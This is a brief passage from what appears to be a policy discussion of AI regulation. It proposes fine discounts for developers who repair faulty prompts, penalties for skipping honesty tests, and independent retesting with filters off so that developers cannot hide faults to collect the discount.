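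For AI, the most promising combination is a discount for prompt repair and a higher penalty for skipping a standard honesty test. The discount should apply to the regulator's fine but not to compensation for victims, and a developer shouldn't receive it twice for the same fault. The regulator would also have to define "repair" carefully, because if a filter counted, a developer could find a fault, hide it within 60 days and collect the discount. An outside team should therefore retest the model with the filter off before the regulator waives any of the fine.
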